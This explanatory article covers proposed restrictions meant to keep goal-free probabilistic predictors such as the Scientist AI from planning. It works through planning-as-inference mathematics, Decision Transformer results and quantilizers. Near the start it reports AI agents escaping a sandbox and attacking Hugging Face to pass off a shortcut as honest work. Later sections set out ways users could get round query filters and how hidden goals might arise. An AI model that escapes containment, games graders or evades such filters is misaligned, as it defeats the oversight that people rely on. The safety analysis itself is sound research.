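# Restrictions on queries, conditions and outputs meant to keep probabilistic inference from becoming planning

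## What are the restrictions, and what are they meant to prevent?

A probabilistic predictor is a computer system that takes a statement, such as "this bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry", and returns the probability that it is true. Some AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, hope to build very powerful predictors that pursue no goals, so that people could get forecasts and scientific hypotheses from them without handing over any decisions. But the calculation that answers a question can also pick out a course of action, because a plan is the answer to a question about which actions lead to success. Researchers therefore propose restrictions on what anyone may ask the system, what it may return and how it is scored in training, so that it makes predictions without planning.

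Recent cases support the worry about systems that do pursue goals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity puzzles escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They had found a shortcut to the puzzle answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could pass the shortcut off as honest work, but the grader checked only whether the answer was correct.

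### Queries, conditioning and intervention

Think of a probabilistic model as a collection of ways the world might be, with a weight on each, the weights adding up to one. A query asks for the probability of a statement y given a context x, written P(y | x). To answer it, strike out every possible world in which x is false, rescale the remaining weights so that they again add up to one, and add up the weight on the worlds where y is true. In symbols, P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x). This is conditioning. (If x has probability zero, the formula divides zero by zero and any answer fits equally well, which gives trouble later.)

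Conditioning describes what follows from learning that something is true, not from making it true. Suppose that over 100 days the air pressure dropped on 20, and a barometer's needle fell on exactly those 20. There were storms on 15 of those 20 days and on 5 of the other 80. Someone who knows nothing about today should put the chance of a storm at 20%. Someone who sees the needle fall can discard the 80 days on which it stayed up, and the chance becomes 75%, because 15 of the remaining 20 days had storms. But if a child opens the case and pushes the needle down, the chance is still 20%, because the push doesn't change the air pressure and gives no evidence about it.

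Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(x) in standard notation. Here P(storm | needle falls) = 0.75, while P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.20. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is any causal process that comes suitably from outside the system, whether or not a person is involved. A forced needle can still have effects. For example, a neighbour who sees the dial may take in her washing whether or not a storm is coming. Conditioning on an event changes the probabilities of its causes and its effects, whereas intervening to bring it about changes only those of its effects.

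The same distinction applies to a predictor's own answers once someone publishes them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats releasing an answer as an intervention, so supposing "the system released 0.7" may change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones.

A modeller starts with a prior, the weights given to possible worlds before seeing any data, and conditions it on the data to get the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prior over theories of how the world works that favours short ones. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The answer to a query is an average over all the theories, weighted by their posterior weights. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally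 well and only one of them implies that a drug is poisonous. The average still reflects the possibility of poison, whereas ordinary training might produce a model that confidently predicts the drug is harmless.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for an interesting question. Bengio and his co-authors use the example of wet grass. It is fairly easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet given that it is raining. It is harder to say how likely rain is given that the grass is wet, because that means summing over all the other things that could have wetted it, such as sleet or a forgotten sprinkler. They therefore want to train a neural network, called the predictor, to approximate the answers.

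### What makes a system an agent

Whether such a network could be an agent depends on how agency is defined. Bengio and colleagues divide it into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A later overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model on the internet, which can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness, the pillar most important to this subject, means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal.

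The last clause of that definition separates preferences from responses to evidence. A forecaster who announces a 75% chance of a storm need not like storms, since different evidence would have produced a different number. If he also sells umbrellas and rounds the number up, he has a preference, because the evidence alone does not explain his forecast. The 2025 paper makes the same distinction for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. A classifier trained on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class has no preference, but it does have one if the training counts one class double. A chess engine also plainly has a preference, for winning over losing.

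A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by this definition, but a few lines of surrounding code can make it behave as if it were. The code adds a goal to the input at every turn, and the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that removing any one pillar would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Fornasiere and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it substantially reduces the risk. The cautious version looks right, because affordances are hard to remove completely. Even a system that only prints numbers affects the world through whoever reads them. The designers target two pillars at once, reducing affordances and trying to eliminate goal-directedness while leaving intelligence free to grow.

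### The Scientist AI

The main current proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which LawZero, a Canadian research organisation, is building. The names of its parts have changed between papers, but its basic design has stayed the same.

The restrictions begin with the training data. Most human text consists of assertions, often made for a purpose, so the designers rewrite it to include its source. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company's claim that its product is safe becomes "Company X stated on a particular date that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous. Whether the product is safe remains an open question for the predictor.

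A world model produces causal theories that would explain the data, and the predictor uses those theories to estimate the probability of any statement in any context. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same probability. The 2026 papers add a generator, or "explainer", which produces intermediate statements that bear on a question, much as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture. The predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the component that evaluates them is neutral.

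The scaffold is ordinary code that calls the predictor and decides what to do with its answers, so the planning happens in code that an auditor can read. The scaffold also runs a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much a proposed answer or action would raise the probability of specified harms, and withholds that answer or action if the increase passes a threshold. In an example from Lu and Bengio, a scaffold proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the scaffold compares those estimates with limits that people have set in advance.

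Much of this is still a specification. The 2026 paper lists what the rewriting of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. In 2025 the authors acknowledged that researchers had tried the inference methods only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate. The formal case for safety is a theorem about how rarely training would produce a dangerous predictor, and it depends on assumptions that a later section examines.

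Machines that only answer questions have an older name, oracle AI. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence so that only its answers got out. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the system while it is contained, so that it is unlikely ever to develop preferences that would need containing.

### The four restrictions

Four restrictions come up again and again in this literature or follow closely from its warnings.

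- **No conditioning on desired outcomes.** Nobody may submit a query that assumes some wanted future result and asks what preceded it.
- **No action variables among the outputs.** The system returns probabilities, and never a value that a person or a machine will carry out.
- **Answers insulated from their effects.** The predictor gives the answer that would be correct if releasing it changed nothing.
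- **Myopic scoring.** Training grades each answer on its own accuracy alone, with no credit for later answers or events.

The first restriction probably looks the oddest, since a question about the past of an imagined future seems harmless. An example is "given that the company's profits double next year, which memo did the director send in January?" This is phrased as a question about history, but an answer that ranks the memos by how probable each one is if profits double comes close to advising which memo to send. Researchers call this planning as inference, and the next section works through it.

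The texts state some restrictions more explicitly than others. Myopic scoring is explicit, as Fornasiere and colleagues write that the training signal "must be myopic". Insulation is nearly as explicit, since the 2025 paper proposes asking for the probability of an event given that the system's output is deleted immediately. For outputs, the same paper specifies that the network takes a question and a candidate answer together and returns the candidate's probability.

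Discussion of a ban on outcome-conditioned queries consists mainly of warnings. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal. They add that requests for action plans might bring back the risks of goal-seeking even if the system was trained without reward. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two limits on what the public may ask. Users could ask questions only in the form that the training data reserves for established facts, and they could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. The second limit only partly overlaps with a ban on outcome-conditioned queries, because a query can assume a wanted result without mentioning an agent.

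### Three places and two dangers

Where a restriction applies matters a good deal. It can apply at the interface, in the software that controls which queries go in and what comes out. It can apply in the training procedure, which includes the data, the score and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network. Or it can hold for the computation the network has learned, that is, what the trained weights do when a query arrives.

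The ban on conditioning on desired outcomes could apply at three levels. At the interface, it is a filter that blocks certain queries. In training, it would mean leaving such queries out of the examples. In the learned computation, it would mean that the network never works out internally which actions would bring about a given result, whatever the query. This last property is much stronger, and a filter does not ensure it. For example, a chess champion's next move is an ordinary thing to ask about, but to predict it well, a model will have to do something very like searching for good moves.

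Designers can write the first two kinds of restriction and an auditor can read them, but nobody writes the learned computation. The 2026 paper treats it as a real possibility that an "inner optimizer", a search process with its own aim, could arise in the weights without anyone putting it there, but argues that dangerous cases would be rare.

There are also two different dangers here, which are easy to run together because both end with a plan that nobody approved.

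In one of them, the predictor itself acquires goals. This could happen even to a system built for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues worry that if training rewarded accuracy over the long run, making the world more predictable would be a good strategy. They also describe a subtler route, through forecasts that come true because people hear them. If several different forecasts would each come true once announced, accuracy does not determine which one to give, and a hidden preference could. Insulated answers and myopic scoring are mainly defences against the predictor acquiring goals.

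In the other case, the predictor has no goals and somebody builds an agent out of it. In the 2025 paper's recipe, a user repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal, external code carries out each answer, and what happens next is included in the following query. According to the paper, a user could do this inadvertently. The goal is in the loop, so the predictor can stay as neutral as its designers hoped. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees cover only the predictor, and they state that a system built around it may be agentic even when the predictor is not.

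The bans on outcome-conditioned queries and on action outputs mostly address the second danger, though they have some bearing on the first. The reason, according to the 2025 paper, is that selecting high-probability plans might mimic maximising a reward, and so create some of the same vulnerabilities in a system that never had a reward. Evidence about one danger tells us little about the other. Proving that the network has no goals would not make the loop any harder to build, and the network could still have a hidden goal in its weights even if the filter on queries were flawless.

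## Why does conditioning on a wanted outcome produce a plan?

A short piece of algebra explains why the question about the director's memos comes so close to a request for advice. Let a stand for an action and S for success, where success means whatever the person asking wants it to mean. The probability that someone takes the action and succeeds is P(S | a) × P(a). It is also P(a | S) × P(S), since the order in which one considers the two events makes no difference. Setting these equal and dividing by P(S) gives Bayes' rule:

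P(a | S) = P(S | a) × P(a) / P(S)

P(S) is the same for every action, so it only rescales the results to add up to one, and the ranking depends on P(S | a) and P(a). P(S | a) is the action's success rate, which a planner would want to know. P(a) is best thought of as habit. For a predictor trained on records of human behaviour, it is roughly how often people in that situation take the action.

### Three plans

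Suppose people facing a problem try plan A 90% of the time, plan B 9% of the time and plan C 1% of the time. A works in 10% of cases, B in 50% and C in 95%. Multiplying each plan's frequency by its success rate gives 0.09, 0.045 and 0.0095, which add up to an overall success rate of 0.1445. Dividing each product by that total gives the probability that each plan was used, given success, which is 0.62 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.07 for C.

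So someone who asks "given that it worked, what did they do?" will mostly hear about A, the worst of the three plans. That answer is correct, because although A fails nine times out of ten, people try it so often that it accounts for most of the recorded successes. Even so, the new probabilities are a better guide to action than the old ones. Someone who picks a plan at random according to the new probabilities succeeds 28% of the time, compared with 14% under the old ones.

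Now feed the result back in. Treat 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07 as the new habits, condition on success again, and repeat.

| Rounds of conditioning | A | B | C | Chance that a plan picked this way succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

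Each round multiplies a plan's weight by its success rate, so after k rounds the weight is proportional to P(a) × P(S | a)^k. C starts with one-ninth of B's weight, but it gains on B by a factor of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 in every round and overtakes it in the fourth. One round therefore reweights habits, but many rounds come close to picking the best plan outright. Making C rarer only delays the point at which it overtakes B, unless its probability is exactly zero. If people tried C once in a million cases, it would pass B in the eighteenth round.

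A single query can have the same effect as many rounds, without anyone feeding results back. Suppose someone picks one plan and tries it on four separate occasions, and it works every time. Inferring which plan it was means multiplying each plan's probability by its success rate four times. This gives the four-round row of the table, where C is the most probable plan.

Because P(S | a) cannot exceed one, conditioning on S can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/P(S), so the limit is higher for less likely outcomes. In the example, a single success has probability 0.1445, so the limit is about 7, and C's share rises by a factor of 6.6. Four successes out of four have a probability of 1.4%, so the limit is 72, and C's share rises by a factor of 59. Assuming a modest success therefore only slightly improves on people's usual actions, while assuming an extraordinary one can produce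 an action that almost nobody takes. It is less clear how good that action would be, because the training data will contain few extraordinary successes, so the predictor may estimate their causes badly.

The example also assumes that a plan's recorded success rate equals the rate at which it would succeed if someone simply adopted it, written P(S | do(a)) in the notation introduced earlier. This is often false of real records. For example, a director may send a bullish memo because she has already seen a full order book. The memo then correlates with high profits without causing them, as the barometer needle does with storms, but a query that conditions on doubled profits will still rank the memo highly.

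### Control as inference

Engineers use this arithmetic on purpose. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables, meaning quantities that a model has to infer, and gave each its own prior. Planning then consisted of computing the posterior over actions, given that the goal is reached within a set number of steps. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, proposed that brains may do something similar. A decision-maker starts by assuming that its actions will bring a reward, and then works back to the actions that make this assumption most plausible. They contrast this with habit, in which a situation triggers a response without any forecast of its results. Like the table above, their scheme needs repetition, and they report that repeating the inference converges on the policy with the most reward. (A policy is a rule giving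 the probability of each action in each state.)

The method works on real machines. Botvinick and Toussaint describe a robot that used it to find a posture for grasping a partly hidden object. *Planning as Inference in Probabilistic Models*, a survey of work up to 2026, lists aggressive autonomous driving and quadrotor flight among the tasks related methods have handled.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, set out the version that later papers usually take as their reference. It starts from an ordinary control problem, in which a system moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and receives a numerical reward r for each choice. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable at every step, called O, which means roughly "this step was optimal". He sets its probability to the exponential of the reward:

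P(O = yes | state, action) = exp(r)

A probability cannot exceed one, so r must be zero or negative. Any reward with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition by subtracting a constant. The exponential is convenient because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. The three plans fit this scheme if each plan's reward is the logarithm of its success rate, which is about −2.30 for A, −0.69 for B and −0.05 for C.

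Conditioning on O being "yes" at every step makes the probability of a sequence of states and actions proportional to the probability that the environment would produce it, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If the environment is deterministic, so that each action has exactly one result, and no action is favoured beforehand, the most probable sequence is the one with the highest total reward. A sequence that earns one unit less is about 2.7 times less probable. Inferring the most probable sequence, given that every step was optimal, therefore produces the best plan.

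The steps of the calculation also resemble planning. To find the probability of each action, Levine's procedure starts at the last step and works backwards, computing for each state and action the probability that everything from there to the end is optimal. The logarithms of these probabilities are a softened form of the "value functions" that conventional planning algorithms compute, which score how good it is to be in a given state. In a deterministic environment they obey the same backward recursion, except that a soft maximum over actions replaces the hard one. This bears on the difference between filtering queries and restricting what a network has learned, because a network that answered outcome-conditioned queries accurately would have to produce numbers that agree with a planner's value calculation, however it computed them and even if its training included no mention of planning.

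Conditioning once still does not give the policy with the highest expected reward. Levine shows that in the deterministic case it gives the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Researchers call this maximum-entropy control. If the prior favours some actions over others, the entropy term becomes a penalty for departing from the prior. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, give the one-step formula, in which each action's probability is proportional to P(a) × exp(r). Replacing exp(r) with success rates gives the first round of the three-plan example.

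Dividing every reward by a number called the temperature adjusts how much the reward counts relative to the prior. As the temperature falls towards zero, the result approaches ordinary reward maximisation. In the three-plan example, a temperature of one quarter multiplies each reward by four, which raises each success rate to the fourth power and gives the four-round row of the table. No sharp boundary on this scale separates prediction from planning.

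Conditioning is still an imperfect way to plan. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, report a "clear and simple shortcoming" in the framing that Levine presents. As Karwowski and Douglas summarise it, the resulting probabilities do not reflect a system's own uncertainty about which actions are good, so the system explores badly. Two other faults matter more here because they affect the answer someone would get by asking a predictor how a success came about.

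### Luck counted as skill

In 2021 Chen and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer, a learning system built around an outcome-conditioned query. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes how such systems work. The training data are logs of the states, actions and return of past runs, where the return is the total reward for the run. A network learns to predict the next action from the current state and the return that the run went on to achieve. A user then enters a high return as though it had already happened. The surrounding code carries out whatever action the network predicts, updates the state and queries the network again.

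The network is trained only to predict, with no explicit search or estimate of which actions are valuable. Conditioning it on a wanted outcome was still enough to make it produce actions, and it did well on the standard benchmarks. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the danger the first restriction is meant to prevent is real, at least for simple tasks.

The benchmarks made this approach look better than it is, though. Paster and colleagues point out that most of them, including Atari games and simulated walking, are deterministic or close to it. A sequence of actions that worked once in a deterministic world will work again, but where chance plays a part, a run may have gone well despite the player's actions.

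They illustrate this with a game of three actions, which appear equally often in the logs. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. The predictor is then asked which action the player took, given a return of 1. The runs that fit are all those with the safe action and half of those with that gamble, so a third of them are successful gambles. A system that acts on this answer gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, whereas the safe action would return 1 every time. More data would not help, because the predictor's answer is already correct for the question, which covers only runs that returned 1 and so leaves out the failed gambles.

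Paster and colleagues tested three methods on this game, on Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. CQL is a conventional method that estimates the value of each action, and ESPER is their own remedy. The scores are average returns over three training runs, scaled so that the best possible policy gets 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
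|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each method was run only three times, but more runs would not change the gambling result, because it follows from the arithmetic. In Connect Four, the naive query beat the conventional planner, so a plan can still be useful even though crediting luck makes it worse.

ESPER still conditions on an outcome, but it replaces each logged run's return with the average return of the run's cluster. One network assigns the runs to clusters, and a second uses the cluster labels to help predict what the environment will do next. Training penalises the first network when its labels improve the second's predictions, so the labels come to describe what the player did and leave out the results of chance. In the gambling game, the clusters could be the three actions. The cluster for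 the gamble described above would have an average return of −2.5, so conditioning on an average of 1 would select only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also prove when the plain query is reliable. With unlimited data and a perfect network, a policy conditioned on a goal reaches it consistently if and only if learning that a run reached the goal would not change the probabilities of what the environment does next, given the actions taken so far. A final score in a game of chance almost never meets this condition, because a high score is evidence of good luck.

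Levine had found the same fault in the formal version. Suppose a safe action always brings a reward of −1, while a gamble brings 0 or −100 with equal probability. The probability that the safe action counts as optimal is exp(−1), or about 0.37. For the gamble, it is the average of exp(0) and exp(−100), or about 0.50. If both actions start out equally likely, conditioning on optimality gives the gamble a probability of about 58%, even though its average reward is −50. The size of a large loss barely affects the result, because the exponential of any large negative reward is close to zero.

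As Levine puts it, the conditioned system behaves as if it could partly control the environment as well as its own actions. His correction lets only the choice of actions depend on the assumed success and keeps the probabilities of what happens next at their true values. The system then compares an average of −50 for the gamble with a certain −1 for the alternative, so it almost never gambles.

Where chance matters, an accurate answer to "which action, given success?" is therefore not the same as good advice about what to do. To get the advice, a user has to depart deliberately from the accurate answer. This gives a little protection against careless users of an accurate predictor, but none against users who know about this step.

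Later work supports this diagnosis. Karwowski and Douglas cite theoretical and experimental papers from 2022 to 2024 which found that naive conditioning fails systematically in stochastic environments, and that separating what a system controls from what it does not improves its behaviour. Their own paper examines a fault that remains even in deterministic environments.

### Later choices that follow the prior

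Karwowski and Douglas give the example of a race in the mountains. A runner chooses between a fast trail over a ridge and a slow trail through a forest, and each trail forks. On the ridge, one branch leads straight to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish, but the trail is so slow that the runner succeeds only three times in four. The best plan is to take the ridge and then the correct branch, which succeeds every time.

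Suppose the prior is a coin toss at every fork. Runners who take the ridge succeed with probability one half, because half of them then go into the chasm. Those who take the forest succeed with probability three quarters. At the starting line, conditioning on success therefore gives the ridge a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40% and the forest 60%, so the system favours the worse trail.

But the same system will also choose at the second fork, and it will condition on success there too. No successful run goes through the chasm, so it will take the correct branch with certainty. The ridge was therefore safe for this runner, but the calculation at the starting line assumed that later choices would be made by coin toss. A useful query would find which trail leads to success if the runner keeps choosing the way it is choosing now.

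Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. Better prediction does not remove it, because every probability in the example is already exact. In practice it would probably look like excessive caution. If a brilliant opening works only with a competent follow-up, and most people botch the follow-up, a predictor of people will give the opening a lower rating, even when the predictor itself will supply the follow-up.

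Some evidence suggests that the two questions often have the same answer. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, the standard way of training neural networks by trial and error. In those experiments, training tended to succeed where the action that looks best when later actions are random is also best when they are optimal, and tended to fail elsewhere. If that holds widely, conditioning once should pick the best action in many of the environments where current methods do well.

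### Retraining on its own outputs

The usual way to fix incoherence is to let the conditioned policy act, train a new predictor on all of its runs, including the failures, and condition that predictor on success again. In the new prior, the runner takes the correct path at the second fork.

In the mountain race, the original coin-tosser succeeds 62.5% of the time. After one round of conditioning, the runner takes the ridge 40% of the time and never goes into the chasm, so the success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. The second round starts from those probabilities and raises the ridge's share to 47%, the third raises it to 54%, and the tenth to 90%. The forest's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

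Karwowski and Douglas prove that this holds in general. The probability of success never falls from one round to the next, and it rises unless, in each state, the actions the policy currently takes are all equally likely to succeed. The sequence of policies always converges, and the limit is an optimal policy if the original prior gave every action in every state a probability above zero. The untried plan in the three-plan example stayed out of reach because it did not meet this condition. A predictor trained on a large, varied body of human text probably meets it for most things people can do, since such predictors rarely assign a probability of exactly zero.

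Karwowski and Douglas also show that, in a deterministic environment, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as multiplying the reward by k and conditioning once, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by k. A developer can therefore do the extra optimisation during training, or a user can do something similar when using the model, for example by drawing many candidate answers and keeping the one that scores best. They cite earlier experiments in which picking the best of several answers from a language model produced behaviour much like that of a model trained on human approval.

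The equivalence fails when the environment involves chance, though only slightly in their worked example. One action leads to a poor state with probability 3/4 and a good state with probability 1/4, and the other leads to each with probability 1/2. Success has a probability of 1/3 in the poor state and 2/3 in the good one. After two rounds of retraining, the first action has a probability of 25/61, or about 0.410. Doubling the reward instead gives 7/17, or about 0.412. The results differ because retraining averages the success probability over the two states and then squares it, whereas doubling the reward squares the success probability in each state before averaging.

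Chance also limits what "optimal" means in the theorem. Karwowski and Douglas state their result for the total reward, but their proof tracks the probability of success, and the two can differ when outcomes depend on chance. In the gamble with a possible loss of 100, success has a probability of 0.50 for the gamble and 0.37 for the safe action, so repeated conditioning would make the gamble more likely to be chosen in every round, reaching about 96% after ten. Retraining corrects the mistake about later choices, but not the optimism about luck when the reward is a matter of degree. When success is a yes or no, as with a memo that either doubles profits or doesn't, maximising its probability is what the user wanted.

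These results are mathematical, with numerical checks in toy environments. Karwowski and Douglas ran no experiments on large networks, and they suggest testing Decision Transformers trained to play games such as chess as a natural next step. It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. Telling a language model that it is an expert who always succeeds is a kind of conditioning, but Karwowski and Douglas note that this is true only in a formal sense, and that its relation to training with rewards is an open problem.

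The retraining loop can arise without anyone setting it up deliberately, which is its most awkward feature for the proposal to build predictors without goals. Suppose people ask a predictor how successes like the one they want came about, act on the answers, and write up what they did and how it went. If those records enter the next version's training data, its prior already leans towards the actions that worked, and asking the same question again amounts to a second round. Real training data would also include a great deal of unrelated material, so the drift would be much slower than in the table, and the theorem gives no rate for that case. The predictor would still drift towards whatever had succeeded by the users' own standards, even if every version was scored only on accuracy.

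## Which conditions would have to be forbidden?

A ban on conditioning on desired outcomes must be precise enough for a person or a program to apply to a query. The obvious rules would forbid conditions that are about the future, that somebody wants to be true, that aren't interventions, or that are too improbable. Each would let some plans through and block some questions that have nothing to do with planning.

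### Conditions about the future

A rule based on dates is attractive because dates are easy to check. A plan leads from an action to a later result, so a query that assumes nothing about the future seems to leave nothing to plan for. The Scientist AI design could support such a rule because the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues already sorts the predictor's variables into past and future. Past variables include the training data and anything that could have helped cause it. A filter could reject every condition that mentions a future variable.

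But a fact about the present can guarantee a future success. Suppose a chemist asks, "given that one of the compounds in this freezer cures malaria, which one is it?" The condition is about the freezer's contents today, but she would learn from the answer what to give her patients. A poisoner could ask the same kind of question. Under the 2026 definition, this condition would probably count as past, because unchanging facts count as past if they could have influenced the data.

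Documents raise a similar problem. A user could give a language model the opening of a report that describes a cure, date it 2040, and ask for the rest. The opening exists today, but a model that treats the date as real has to work out how the cure came about. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave their best guess that the models of the time mostly responded to such dates by producing what someone might write today while pretending to be in the future. One model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The evidence was patchy, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Even if they were right, a developer could change this behaviour, for example by labelling every training text with its true date and web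 address.

A user can ask about the past instead. The answer to "In the last year when profits doubled, which memo had the director sent?" gives much the same advice as the answer to the version about next year. This should hold in the Scientist AI design, which requires the predictor to explain future events by the same causal mechanisms as past ones.

The rule would block ordinary scenario forecasts, such as how often Rotterdam will flood if the sea rises by half a metre by 2080. A better version would forbid only conditions that come later than the event being asked about. This would allow the flood forecast and still stop the question about next year's profits. But it would also still allow the freezer question, and it would stop a doctor from asking how likely it is that a patient has a disease today if next week's test comes back positive, which she needs to know when deciding whether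 to order the test.

### Conditions that somebody wants to be true

A rule against conditions that someone wants to come true is closer to the real concern, because a query becomes a plan when someone wants the result, but the query doesn't include that wish. A buyer may hope that "house prices fall by 10% next year", a seller may fear it, and a bank may use it as a routine scenario to test its reserves. An accurate predictor gives all three the same answer. A filter would have to guess at users' motives, and a user with bad motives could lie about them.

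If the filter instead blocked anything that people in general want, it would block most questions that assume good news. Engineers could not ask how long a bridge is likely to last given that it passes its inspection, and doctors could not ask about the risk of relapse given that a patient recovers.

The user may also want something in the answer rather than in the condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest obtaining AI safety research by asking what researchers would write after a disaster had destroyed the world's chip factories. They even consider an all-out nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to carry on working. Nobody wants these disasters, but they are in the condition because they would slow AI development and give the imagined researchers more time to write the papers the user wants. A ban on desired conditions would allow this query, although its purpose is to obtain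 a particular result.

### Interventions only

A stronger proposal is to allow only suppositions of the form do(x). Intervening to bring about an event gives no evidence about its causes, so P(a | do(S)) = P(a) for any action a that comes before S. In the example of the three plans, the answer would just describe people's existing habits. Forecasts of what follows from a supposed event would still work, which is an advantage over a rule about dates.

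Taken literally, though, the rule would make the predictor almost useless. A doctor who enters a patient's fever wants to know what caused it, and intervening on the fever removes that information. A sensible version of the rule would condition on what people have observed and intervene on what they merely suppose. This seems the best wording so far, because it separates evidence from wishful supposition without anyone having to guess what the user wants.

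This approach also has drawbacks. According to the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one intended use of the Scientist AI is to design experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A standard way to choose an experiment is to estimate how much each possible result would change the probabilities of the competing theories, which requires conditioning on results nobody has seen yet. Some interventions are also ambiguous. "Set the company's profits to double" doesn't specify whether the company sells more or falsifies its accounts, and the consequences would be very different.

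Users could get around the rule in two ways. They could enter a desired outcome as though they had observed it. To prevent this, the software would need its own trustworthy record of what people have observed. Users could also ask for P(S | do(a)), the chance of success if someone took the action. By asking this about every available action, they could pick the one most likely to succeed without conditioning on success.

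The interventional part of the Scientist AI design is also incomplete. The 2026 paper requires the predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own released answers, but the paper's formal language of statements does not yet include the do notation. The paper leaves that addition to future work.

### A limit on improbable conditions

The remaining candidate ignores dates and motives and looks only at how surprising the condition is. An action a and an event E cannot both happen more often than the action happens, so P(a and E) is at most P(a). Dividing by P(E) gives:

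P(a | E) ≤ P(a) / P(E)

In the example of the three plans, E was success and had a probability of 0.14, which limited the increase in a plan's probability to a factor of about seven. But E can be any event, and if its probability is one in a billion, conditioning on it can make a plan up to a billion times more likely.

If the software rejects any condition with a probability below 1%, conditioning can't make any outcome more than 100 times as likely as it was before. If one in a million ordinary answers would cause serious harm, at most one in 10,000 would do so after conditioning. The main advantage of this limit over a list of forbidden topics is that nobody has to specify the harm in advance.

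The cap cannot apply to everything in the context, because ordinary evidence is extremely improbable when taken together. A medical record with 30 yes-or-no entries, each as likely to go one way as the other, has a probability of about one in a billion. The cap therefore has to apply to what the user supposes, given the evidence K that people already have:

P(a | E, K) ≤ P(a | K) / P(E | K)

The cap again depends on separating observations from suppositions, and it must cover all the suppositions jointly. Nine suppositions that each have a probability of one in ten, given the ones before, would each meet a 1% minimum, but their joint probability is one in a billion.

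Another problem is that the probability of E presumably has to come from the predictor itself. The bound is a theorem about consistent probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that a real predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution. Its answers for P(a), P(E) and P(a | E) might therefore break the inequality. The scaffold could query the predictor for all three and reject the answer if they do, but this would not catch errors that are consistent with one another. A rarity cap also depends on the predictor's estimates of unusual events, while the paper's accuracy argument concerns typical queries and leaves room for large errors on unusual ones.

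Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only the change from the starting probabilities. If people often commit some kind of fraud to double their profits, that fraud will be a fairly probable answer even under a mild condition. The cap works by excluding questions that condition on improbable events, and these include the most valuable ones, such as how to cure a disease after decades of unsuccessful research.

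### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a type of agent called a quantilizer, which uses the same trade-off. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal and picks at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction, of the base distribution. MIRI's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market. An agent that always took the most profitable action might cause a crash that nobody had told it to avoid, but a quantilizer will rarely cause one if people rarely do.

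Picking from the top tenth of actions is the same as conditioning on the event "this action is in the top tenth", which has a probability of 0.1. By the bound above, this can make no action more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm from relying on the quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if the designers left something important out of the goal.

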